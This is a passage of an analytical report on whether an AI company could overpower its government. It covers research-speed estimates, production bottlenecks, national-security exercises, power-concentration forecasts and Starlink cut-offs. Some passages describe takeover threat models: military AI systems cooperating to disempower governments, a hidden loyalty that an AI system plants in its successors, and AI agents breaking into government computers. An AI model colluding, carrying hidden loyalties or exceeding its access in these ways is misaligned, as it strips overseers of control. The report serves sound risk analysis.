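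In this scenario, a company runs a large civilian industry openly and has to hide only its plan to use the factories for weapons, and only until they have been converted. That is much easier than hiding the factories themselves. A chief executive could also try to build an armed force in secret from the start, but Forethought calls this "riskier and less plausible". The scenario depends on civilian industry converting quickly to weapons production, which Gilli and Gilli doubt. However, they studied specialised factories, and general-purpose robots might be easier to switch to new work.

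### How many researchers a company could run

Forethought estimates the size of the AI workforce that the largest AI company could have in 2030. It relies on a projection by the research group Epoch AI that this company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips, which are widely used for AI. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, but developers get about 40 per cent of that in practice. Together, the chips would perform about 8 × 10²² operations a second, which Forethought rounds up to 10²³.

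Published estimates of the human brain's computing power run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company's 10²³ operations a second could run between one million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) of them. AI systems can work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as the average American worker. The company would therefore have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers.

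About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide, so the low estimate is a quarter of that workforce, and the high one is 2,500 times as large. Forethought thinks the high end is more likely, partly because AI would probably find ways to run AI more cheaply.

It also says that AI from a single project could put more mental labour into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. This is not true at the low end, with 5 million AI workers. If a tenth of the world's researchers work on weapons, they do 20 million years of work in a decade. Five million AI workers would need four years to match that, while 50 billion would need less than four hours.

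The inputs to this calculation are guesses about chips that companies have not yet bought and AI that does not yet exist. The calculation also assumes that the company would use all of its computing power for weapons research, leaving none for customers or for improving the AI. If a million researchers shared one test range, they would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

### How fast the loop might run

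In Forethought's report, co-author Tom Davidson gave a 40 per cent chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of AI progress in the first four months, a ninefold speed-up. On those assumptions, a company with a four-month lead would be as far ahead of its rivals as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph.

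The model behind this estimate is in a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). It describes a company that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Better software gives the company more research labour, which produces still better software, while the number of chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025) had already argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips.

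The result depends mainly on three quantities:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, *r*, determine what happens next. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of the software's efficiency takes less time than the one before. If it is below 1, each takes longer. They use 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
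- The distance to the limit is how much better software can get before it stops improving. They put it at 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

In the model, each doubling takes 2 raised to the power *p*(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, where *p* reflects how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. Three years of recent progress is roughly a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, which implies that software efficiency has doubled about every seven months. An eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 27 days. The table shows how long ten doublings would then take if the limit were far away and *p* were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration.

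| Returns to research (*r*) | Months to make three years' progress |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 1.2 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 |

With these numbers, the median values of the first two quantities give three years' progress in seven months rather than four. A larger initial speed-up would shorten that time, and a speed-up of 16 would halve every figure in the table. Davidson and Houlden ran the full model many times with values drawn from their ranges. About 60 per cent of the runs produced at least three years' progress within a year, and about 40 per cent did so within four months. About 20 per cent produced ten years' progress within a year.

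Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in its exact numbers. It leaves out any pause for people to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or take legal advice. It also assumes that extra research labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. They mention that Erdil and Barnett doubt such a burst would take algorithms beyond a single tenfold improvement. However, the model's assumption that the number of chips stays fixed is cautious, because a company would presumably keep buying them.

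### From better AI to better weapons

Weapons research may depend on slow experiments, so a ninefold speed-up in AI software need not make it nine times faster. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that the next decade brings a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. In this scenario, before the last of them first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's working life.

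The factor of ten is an assumption, which Pruet and colleagues use to show how unprepared military planners are for such a change. Others expect faster or slower progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and list new weapons of mass destruction among the dangers. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote Kapoor and Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science down, because researchers could keep using a wrong theory for longer if it gives good predictions.

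Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science, though they thought the case for a large effect was quickly getting stronger. More recently, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. AI can now do some original design work, though a new weapon would be a much bigger project than an electronic device.

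### Why factories would slow everything down

Suppose a weapon would normally take 36 months to design and another 24 to test and produce. If AI made the design work nine times faster, design would take 4 months, but testing and production would still take 24. The whole project would take 28 months instead of 60, so it would be only about twice as fast. Even if design took no time, the weapon would not be ready for two years.

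If a rival starts four months later and works at the same speed, it has only just begun when the leader finishes its design. By the old standard, the rival is then three years behind. But it finishes its own design four months later and fields its weapon in month 32, so the leader has only four months in which nobody else has the weapon, although Cotra is right that the same few months can mean a much wider gap in capability.

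The leader would have a much longer lead if its rival never got the AI research feedback loop. The rival would then need the full 60 months after its late start and would field its weapon in month 64, three years after the leader. Forethought suggests that the leader could keep others from automating their research by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their projects.

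Even without such a weapons programme of its own, the host government can stop the leader if it notices in time. It might miss the design stage altogether. Pruet and colleagues point out that the need for human researchers has made scientific progress partly visible to other countries, and that outsiders may find it essentially impossible to see what AI discovers inside a small data centre. Testing and production are harder to hide, and in this example the government has two years to notice the deliveries, building work and electricity use.

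Shorter production times would change this. The Japanese police took about eight months to get from Aum's suspicious purchases to a raid. The table assumes that a government starts an equally slow investigation on the day the leader begins testing and production.

| Testing and production | Leader fields weapon | Rival fields weapon | When the raid comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Month 28 | Month 32 | 16 months before the weapon is ready |
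| 12 months | Month 16 | Month 20 | 4 months before |
| 6 months | Month 10 | Month 14 | 2 months too late |
| 2.4 months | Month 6.4 | Month 10.4 | Almost 6 months too late |

The first two rows look the most realistic for a company that has to build its own factories. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, say that a new factory usually takes one to two years to build, though determined builders have finished very ambitious ones in less than a year. They expect physical production to speed up later than AI research, and more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained it, but making millions of humanoid robots will take years even after somebody develops a perfect one.

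The last row uses their estimate of how much AI could raise physical output before such robots exist. AI could direct human workers in real time through cameras and microphones, and plan the work of whole factories. They guess that this would double what each worker produces and triple what firms get out of their workers, while people who had lost office jobs would move into manual work and double the number of manual workers. Together these changes would increase output about tenfold. If production time fell in the same proportion, 24 months would become 2.4 months.

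That would be a generous reading, because producing ten times as much does not mean producing the first unit ten times sooner. A tenfold gain of this kind would also come from reorganising a whole economy rather than one company. In a secret build-out, thousands of human workers wearing cameras would be potential witnesses, so a company that wanted none would have to wait until robots could do the work.

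### When a head start in production is worth having

Robots that build factories and more robots could make production grow exponentially. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots might at first double in about a year. American manufacturers' annual output is worth about half as much as their equipment and buildings, which suggests a doubling time of two years, but Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten it.

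Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar answer from US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. He calculates that an economy with no human workers could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. He assumes no new technology apart from AI that can do human work, including operating robots.

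Growth would be slower at first because today's economy has few autonomous robots and is short of the machine tools needed to make more. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation takes about four. A company planning a secret build-out would be at this slow early stage and would have to compete with everyone else for machines and construction workers.

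Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. For a lead of any length, the leader's advantage is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time, if its rival starts from the same size and grows at the same rate.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.12 times the rival's production |
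| 1 year | 1.26 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 week | More than 100,000 times |

If industry doubled every year, a four-month lead would give an army only 26 per cent more drones, and it could still expect to lose if everything else were against it. The same lead would be overwhelming if industry doubled every week. Davidson and Hadshar think that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples don't show that anyone can build machines that reproduce as quickly. They describe their paper as a rough research note and say they have less confidence than usual in its conclusions.

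The leader in AI might not also lead in industry. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. An American company with the best AI might still have fewer factories than a Chinese competitor with slightly worse AI.

### Growing larger than the state

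Forethought briefly mentions that a company with a monopoly on advanced AI might gain power without any weapon. It might keep growing faster than the rest of the country's economy until it owned almost everything. It could do this legally and peacefully, and in effect become the government. Forethought does not say how likely this is.

Suppose a company produces 1 per cent of a country's output and doubles in size every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent. The company would produce more than everyone else combined after about seven years. Heavy taxes on the company would delay this. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, and at that rate the company would take about twelve years.

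Those are long periods for a government to do nothing, though governments can be slow. Forethought points out that antitrust cases often take years, that American law permits a monopoly if the company has not behaved anti-competitively, and that a rich company can delay new legislation or hide its size behind subsidiaries. But a company that owned most of a country's factories would not necessarily control the police, who could still seize the factories. To prevent that, it would need the government's protection or an armed force of its own.

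### How far apart the developers are now

The worked example assumed that the rival was four months behind, which is consistent with Cotra's observation in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score combining many tests of AI systems. However, a ranking does not show how many months separate them.

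A high score also does not show that a model can run a weapons programme. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee there, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index. Models that cannot yet replace a research group's staff could still speed up their work a great deal. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

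Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far a company can get ahead of everybody else. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot publish such models. Forethought cites one of DeepSeek's as a sign that developers may increasingly be able to get close to the best systems with relatively little computing power. A government could run an open-weight model on its own computers even if every AI company refused to sell to it. But during a fast feedback loop, a months-old model might be of little use against the latest one.

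All these comparisons use released models, but companies also have better, unreleased ones. Forethought notes that Anthropic finished developing one version of Claude by March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 but had not released it four months later. If progress were nine times as fast as it has been recently, a three-month delay would hide advances that would take more than two years at the recent pace.

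Companies may also release a weaker version of what they have. Anthropic explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Cybersecurity and biology are two of the fields that matter most for weapons, so people who judge a developer by the product everyone can buy will underestimate what it could do in them. Outsiders cannot tell how large the hidden part of a lead is, because rivals have unreleased models too and outsiders cannot compare them.

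According to Forethought, the cost of training the most advanced models has been rising about 2.5-fold each year, which favours the richest companies. But the computing power needed to reach any given level of performance has been falling threefold each year, which helps everyone else catch up. In Epoch AI's data, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty did in the following years.

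### The army a company would have to beat

The calculations so far stop when the company fields a weapon, but the company would then have to use it against an army. Steckler, who used to command a company of soldiers in the US Army, thinks that people who worry about AI greatly underestimate this step (*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, 2026). He was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents that controlled the entire internet and the power grid could have disabled hardly any of it.

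Most American military equipment is offline, under guard, and needs a crew to operate. Even drones with some AI need people to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. An attacker trying to disarm the country would have to deal with thousands of aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships, and the people who run them.

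Steckler also doubts that the armed forces will hand this equipment over to AI quickly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The system that controls American nuclear weapons used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but argues that it would have to overcome all of them while the world grew more alert to the danger.

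He is writing about AI that escapes human control, and some of his points are weaker when applied to a company. A company with its own weapons would not need to hack a helicopter, and guarding a hangar does not protect ministers in the capital. During the successful coups in Dahomey and Ghana, most of the army's equipment worked, but nobody used it to save the government. Armies that take decades to give up horses may also be slow to defend themselves against a weapon they have never seen.

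These replies don't refute Steckler's strongest argument, which is that physical bottlenecks would take a long time to overcome. The bottlenecks would slow down a company as much as they would a rogue AI. A company could avoid most of them only if it already had large automated factories, and by then the government would have had years to worry about what the factories were for.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues that people overstate the advantage of being first to use AGI in war. He does not claim to know whether AGI is coming soon, but he argues that even a perfect intelligence would win less than one might expect.

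Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so no plan can guarantee victory. Germany outwitted the French and British when it conquered France in 1940, but they could have cut off and surrounded the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. Even if an AGI found the best plan available, that plan could still fail. New military AI would probably also have blind spots, which a determined enemy would look for.

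Speed would not be decisive either. Armies now survive heavy firepower by spreading out, hiding and giving up ground to gain time, and Weisiger writes that "all the intelligence in the world" cannot get around a well-prepared defence. In Ukraine, each side has used jamming equipment and simple netting against the other's drones. Any system that gives one side a big advantage becomes the other's main target, so an army that relied on it would constantly have to replace its losses. The rate at which its factories could produce replacements would limit what the army could achieve.

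Weisiger adds that nuclear weapons would still protect the states that have them, and that winning battles would not make people obey. He suspects AGI could make occupation harder, because people who believed they were hearing AGI propaganda might resist more stubbornly.

These arguments are convincing for a long war between two capable states, but a coup may last only a day or two. The government would have no time to invent the equivalent of netting, and the attackers might not need to replace their losses. Nuclear weapons would not help much against an enemy in the capital. Weisiger also compares AGI with today's advanced armies, and his conclusion might not hold against weapons decades ahead of theirs. He says that a country without modern forces would be at an even greater disadvantage, so a company might do much better against a weak state than against its own government.

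If the coup did not succeed at once, most of Weisiger's points would apply again. The surviving forces would disperse and look for weaknesses, probably with help from a rival company's AI, while the company tried to defend its factories and replace its losses. A group that could not do both would need to win on the first day and persuade the rest of the country that resistance was hopeless.

Even an exaggerated lead could be dangerous if governments believed in it. Weisiger expects military AI to be destabilising only if leaders accept claims that it will have large and immediate effects. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller makes the related point that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government might therefore raid or sabotage a company that seemed months away from a decisive weapon but was actually two years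 away.

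## Exercises, expert interviews and forecasts

Officials have not yet had to react to a company that seemed close to a decisive lead, so nobody knows what they would do. Researchers have asked people to act out similar decisions, interviewed national security leaders about AI, and estimated who might end up in control.

### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND runs two-hour exercises in which the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. RAND says a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the players weigh options from their staffs and recommend a course of action to the president. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Together they spent more than 1,400 hours in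 the exercises, which implies about 13 people per session. According to the web page of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the total number of simulations is in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race with China. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American AI company asks for direct government support. Its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company says amounts to AGI.

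The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. Their advice depended on whether AGI would give its owner a durable first-mover advantage, so they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. Those who believed in such an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Others put safety first and would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

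These results fit the theory that fear of a sudden shift in power encourages early action. But the players came with their own beliefs, so the exercises can't show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice. Players who already wanted to confront China may have more readily believed in the advantage.

The players were also generous to AI companies. They often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give laboratories sensitive or even classified data. Such support would greatly help a company that secretly planned to overpower its government. The scenario encouraged this generosity because the company asked for help and the threat came from abroad. Officials might be much less friendly to a company that refused to let them see its work.

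Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", and the exercises seem most useful for finding things a government would need but may not have. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. It proposes measures including better monitoring of proliferation and more intelligence and counterintelligence work, which would also help a government find a private weapons project.

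Other governments are rehearsing too. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian research organisation, held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. If such exercises work, officials will react faster in a real crisis, and a company will be less likely to overpower a government.

### Games with companies as players

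RAND's players all advise one government, so none of them tries to outwit it on the company's behalf. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, by contrast, teams can represent companies such as Google or Baidu as well as the United States and China, and they compete to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

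In the games, several teams often finished the race together, which left little room for one company to gain a large lead. Companies tended to side with their own governments, and governments sometimes nationalised them. Teams in second place sometimes attacked the leader. These patterns suggest that a successful company is more likely to become an arm of its government than to overpower it. But they are observations by the people who ran the games, not a count of how often companies beat governments.

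A count would have limited value anyway. Suppose a company would overpower its government in 8 per cent of real races. If games copied reality perfectly, six of them would have a 61 per cent chance of showing no such case, while 43 would have a 3 per cent chance. So 43 games could be enough to estimate a rough frequency, but only under the game's rules. If the rules let a government nationalise a company just by announcing it, the players will never discover whether the company's engineers would have obeyed. Players also risk nothing by being bold, whereas a real chief executive would risk prison.

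The people who ran Intelligence Rising may also have influenced the results. They were unpaid for roughly half the games and often for the others too, so money was probably not their main motive. But the game is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks as well as to explore possible futures, and a facilitator who thinks races are dangerous may steer players towards a dangerous race.

The AI Futures Project has also run tabletop exercises, but is better known for a written scenario, *AI 2027*. In the version of the story that Cotra mentions in *Could a company overpower nations*, the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries cooperate to disempower both governments, and the AI company's leaders do not end up in charge either. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the scenario as roughly their most likely course of events, but a story this detailed can be more likely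 than any other and still be improbable. The authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, later than the story's.

### What national security leaders told OpenAI

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and experts on the economics of AI for their paper on AI and international security. They list OpenAI, which published the paper, as their affiliation, so an AI company's own team chose whom to interview and which answers to print.

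The interviewees often said that the decisive factor was whether armed forces and other institutions could fit AI into their doctrine, operations and decisions. Richard Danzig, who led the study of Aum Shinrikyo, said that a feast is no use if "your jaw is wired shut". Another interviewee thought that leaders had enough information about AI but had a "visceral belief gap", and would not take the technology seriously until they used it themselves.

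An army that adopts AI slowly could be unable to defend itself against a company that uses AI for everything, but the company would also have few military AI systems to subvert. The company would itself struggle to adopt AI once it moved from software to weapons, because AI companies have no experience of fighting.

The interviewees disagreed about whether AI would produce a single dominant leader. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that being first mattered most, and that a developer who "goes quiet" to build fusion power or a $500 electric car could own the world's economy. This resembles a secret private lead in weapons research, but the advantage would come from products. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of innovation, described innovations "bubbling up around the world" in places that had not produced them before. That could also upset the balance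 of power, but would make it harder for any one company to dominate.

None of the interviewees expressed confidence that they could predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

The paper is about relations between countries and mostly assumes that companies and their governments cooperate. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. They conclude that governments will gain access to technology from an effort comparable in scale to their own defence research. That follows only if the companies share the technology, and Cotra worries that a company might keep its best AI for itself.

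Pruet and colleagues briefly consider small groups. If the most important capabilities need far more computing power than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China could develop them. If they need very little, small groups might be able to develop destabilising military capabilities. A company that could afford the computing power but had few competitors would fall between these extremes.

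Several interviewees wanted governments to work more closely with technology companies. They may well be right, but the company that published their advice hopes to work with governments, so it had an interest in publishing it.

### A forecast of who might end up in control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter, gives estimates that bear much more directly on private takeovers. Nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Routes led only by the head of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points of this. Nonplus keeps this figure low mainly because the company's own government would be able to notice the company's growing power and stop it.

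Both numbers are conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on people solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. If someone thought there was a 50 per cent chance of both happening, the 8 per cent would add only 4 percentage points to the overall probability. A takeover using a secret new weapon would presumably be less likely still, because a company leader might also gain control in other ways.

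However, controlling humanity's future is much more ambitious than overpowering one government. The 8 per cent would not include a company that toppled a weak state, a company that held its home country's capital city for a month before losing it, or a takeover that left 200 people in charge. The chance that a private group defeats some government at some point could therefore be higher than 8 per cent.

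Most private forces lost when their own governments turned on them, which suggests that governments have the means to stop a company. It is less clear that a government would see the danger in time. RAND's players worried about this because they had to judge a company's technical claims without a quick way to check them. A secret build-out would make the danger even harder to spot in time.

Heads of government play a part in more than half of the 23 per cent. Nonplus gives the most weight to two routes. In one, an authoritarian state pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, a democracy's elected leader teams up with a top AI company. That leader has the most authority to send in the police, so the partnership would remove the company's main obstacle. The company could supply AI to replace officials who might refuse illegal orders.

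But in this second case, one part of the government would have used the company to overpower the rest, rather than the company overpowering the government itself. The company's leaders might then have no protection from their partner. Bob Denard's mercenaries held power in the Comoros only while their foreign sponsors allowed it, and Prigozhin was dead two months after his mutiny. A company that controlled the AI systems its partner relied on might be in a stronger position than Denard or Prigozhin.

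These forecasts rest largely on personal judgement. Nonplus gives wide ranges, and describes its numbers as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose mistakes, but small changes in the parts may still change the result a great deal. Suppose a company must overcome three obstacles, and its chances of doing so are 50, 40 and 40 per cent. Its overall chance is 8 per cent. If each chance were ten percentage points higher, the overall chance would be 15 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be less than 4 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether they should estimate such a chance at 40 or 50 per cent.

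### Other judgements

Other writers sound more worried, but they describe the risk in words rather than numbers. When Forethought announced its report on AI-enabled coups, it called them "comparable in importance to AI takeover". That judgement covers how bad a coup would be as well as how likely it is, so it does not conflict with an estimate of 8 per cent. Forethought also suggested that the best strategy for taking over the world might be to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI. The host government would then be the most valuable target as well as the main obstacle.

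Cotra considers the situation "extremely precarious" even if AI systems do what people want, especially if AI research speeds up sharply. She and nonplus may disagree mainly about how fast that would happen. A government that has years to watch a company grow can use its courts and police, but it might not get the chance if the company pulls ahead within a few months.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report, expects the process to be messier. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she imagined an America that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, using biased AI systems from large technology companies, and voters with no jobs elect whoever offers the best handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. This scenario does not require a robot army, though Hadshar is also very concerned about seizures of power.

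In one of her examples, a chief executive has an AI system build a hidden loyalty into its successor, which does the same to the next. The company sells these systems to the government and the armed forces. The chief executive could later order the systems to take over, or just have them ignore certain orders, without needing to seize sites such as radio stations.

Hadshar thinks the greatest danger comes from combinations of routes. If she is right, adding up separate routes could be misleading. A company might use its wealth to gain influence, spread confusion about what it was doing, and seize power only at the end. Several organisations might also share control, with far more than 25 people in charge. Nonplus's 23 per cent would leave out that outcome, even if elections no longer mattered much.

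Hadshar accepts that she is predicting something far more extreme than anything in the past. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP. Hadshar said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never improved beyond its current level.

These judgements are not independent. Hadshar works at Forethought, whose newsletter published nonplus's estimates, and people who read and comment on each other's drafts tend to share assumptions. A survey of generals, police chiefs or historians of coups might produce quite different numbers.

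Some forecasters have a good record on AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 correctly anticipated chatbots, American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Lifland ranked first on the leaderboard of RAND's forecasting project. But forecasters improve by making many predictions and learning which were wrong, and nobody has had that practice in predicting whether a company will overthrow a government.

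## What technology companies have been able to do to states

A technology company could withhold something a state depends on, cause it damage, or take control of it. Companies have withheld services from governments and armies, sometimes with serious effects in war. One company's AI agents have broken into government computers, apparently without anyone at the company intending it. No technology company has taken control of a state.

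### Starlink in 2022

The best-documented case of a company withholding technology from a state involves Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. The first terminals reached Ukraine on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion. By autumn 2025 the country had about 200,000 terminals, according to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026). One artilleryman said that live drone video let his unit start watching a target and open fire within three to five minutes.

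In September 2022 Elon Musk refused to provide Starlink coverage near Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. Ukraine wanted the coverage for an attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol, and Musk reportedly feared that the attack would provoke nuclear retaliation. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage, and Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

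In *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a Reuters investigation published in The Asian Age, three people familiar with the order said that around 30 September 2022 Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that, as a result, troops failed to surround a Russian position in Beryslav.

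SpaceX called the reporting "inaccurate" but did not say what was wrong with it. A few months earlier, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." Four people on the Ukrainian side described the blackout, but only the three insiders connected it with an order from Musk, and Reuters could not establish how long the blackout lasted. The shutdown seems to have prevented an encirclement, but Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

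If the insiders are right, one businessman stopped part of an army's operation from an office in California. But he did not coerce Ukraine in Schelling's sense, because he made no demand. The soldiers who lost their connection did not know whether the cause was sabotage or a technical fault. Ukrainian forces lost service again on 24 July 2025, when Starlink failed worldwide for nearly two and a half hours. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine's battlefield comms* (2025) reports that SpaceX blamed its own software. A Ukrainian commander said that his units had carried out combat missions without video, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025).

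### Two armies lose their connection

Russia's army also used Starlink, although SpaceX does not offer the service in Russia. By January 2026 Russian units were fitting large numbers of attack drones with terminals. Ukraine's defence minister asked SpaceX to stop this, and on 1 February the company switched off every terminal in Ukraine except those on a list his ministry had approved.

BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone operator who thought the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack. Other Ukrainian soldiers noticed little difference, or thought the weather and troop rotations might explain it. Russian officers said on television that the loss had not affected them. More detached observers did see an effect. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, judged that the block was already making it harder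 for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines. Hancock (2026) reported in *Ukraine Advances in Zaporizhzhia After Russian Troops Lose Starlink Access* that, according to a senior NATO official, Ukraine had gained ground in the Zaporizhzhia region after Russian units lost access.

So a private company probably weakened the army of Russia, a nuclear-armed great power, within days. But it acted at a government's request, and the Russians kept fighting with radios and cables.

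In October 2026 Ukraine had the same problem with Starshield, the military version of Starlink. According to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026), Ukrainian drones began losing their connections above 160 kilometres an hour on 14 October. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again. Kuragina cites a volunteer project that recorded 71 per cent fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the previous month's average. That figure covers only one day, but a Ukrainian commander also said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that the limits also hampered Ukraine's defence against Russian drones, according to CBS News' *Ukraine still unable to intercept Russian drones due to Starlink restrictions* (2026).

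This time the pressure apparently came from SpaceX's host government. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, carried by The Straits Times, 2026). President Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries for high energy prices and wanted them to stop. A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides on any limits.

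The pressure achieved very little. On 15 October Zelensky said that the refinery strikes would resume (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine to resume refinery strikes after U.S. cuts intelligence sharing, Starlink*, 2026). Ukraine hit a refinery as Starlink service was returning (Ravid, *Ukraine hits Russian refinery as Starlink satellite services are restored*, 2026), then paused the strikes for two weeks, until 30 October. YAC News, relaying the Wall Street Journal, attributes the pause to American pressure (*Ukraine resumes strikes on Russian refineries after pause due to sustained pressure*, 2026). But American officials had also threatened to stop sharing intelligence about Russian missile launches, so the satellite limits may have contributed little to the pause.

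SpaceX or the American government lifted the limits on 24 October, but by 12 November Zelensky was complaining of new "systematic speed restrictions" (Cook, 2026, *Ukraine hit by new "systematic" Starshield restrictions, says Zelensky*). Nobody has publicly settled who imposed these. Musk says he restricted only Starlink, Ukraine says SpaceX cited a technical issue, and NATO cannot tell (Vivdych, 2026, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*). Ukraine's contract for Starshield is with the American government and runs out in 2027 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says*). The restrictions would work badly as a threat if Ukraine could not tell whom it had to satisfy.

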